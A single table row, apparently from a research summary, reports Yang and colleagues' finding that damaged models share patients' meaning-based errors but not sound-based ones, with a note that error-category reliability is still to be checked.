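| Yang and colleagues: damaged models share patients' errors of meaning but not of sound | Predicted in advance; reliability of each error category still to check | A difference between patients and models |
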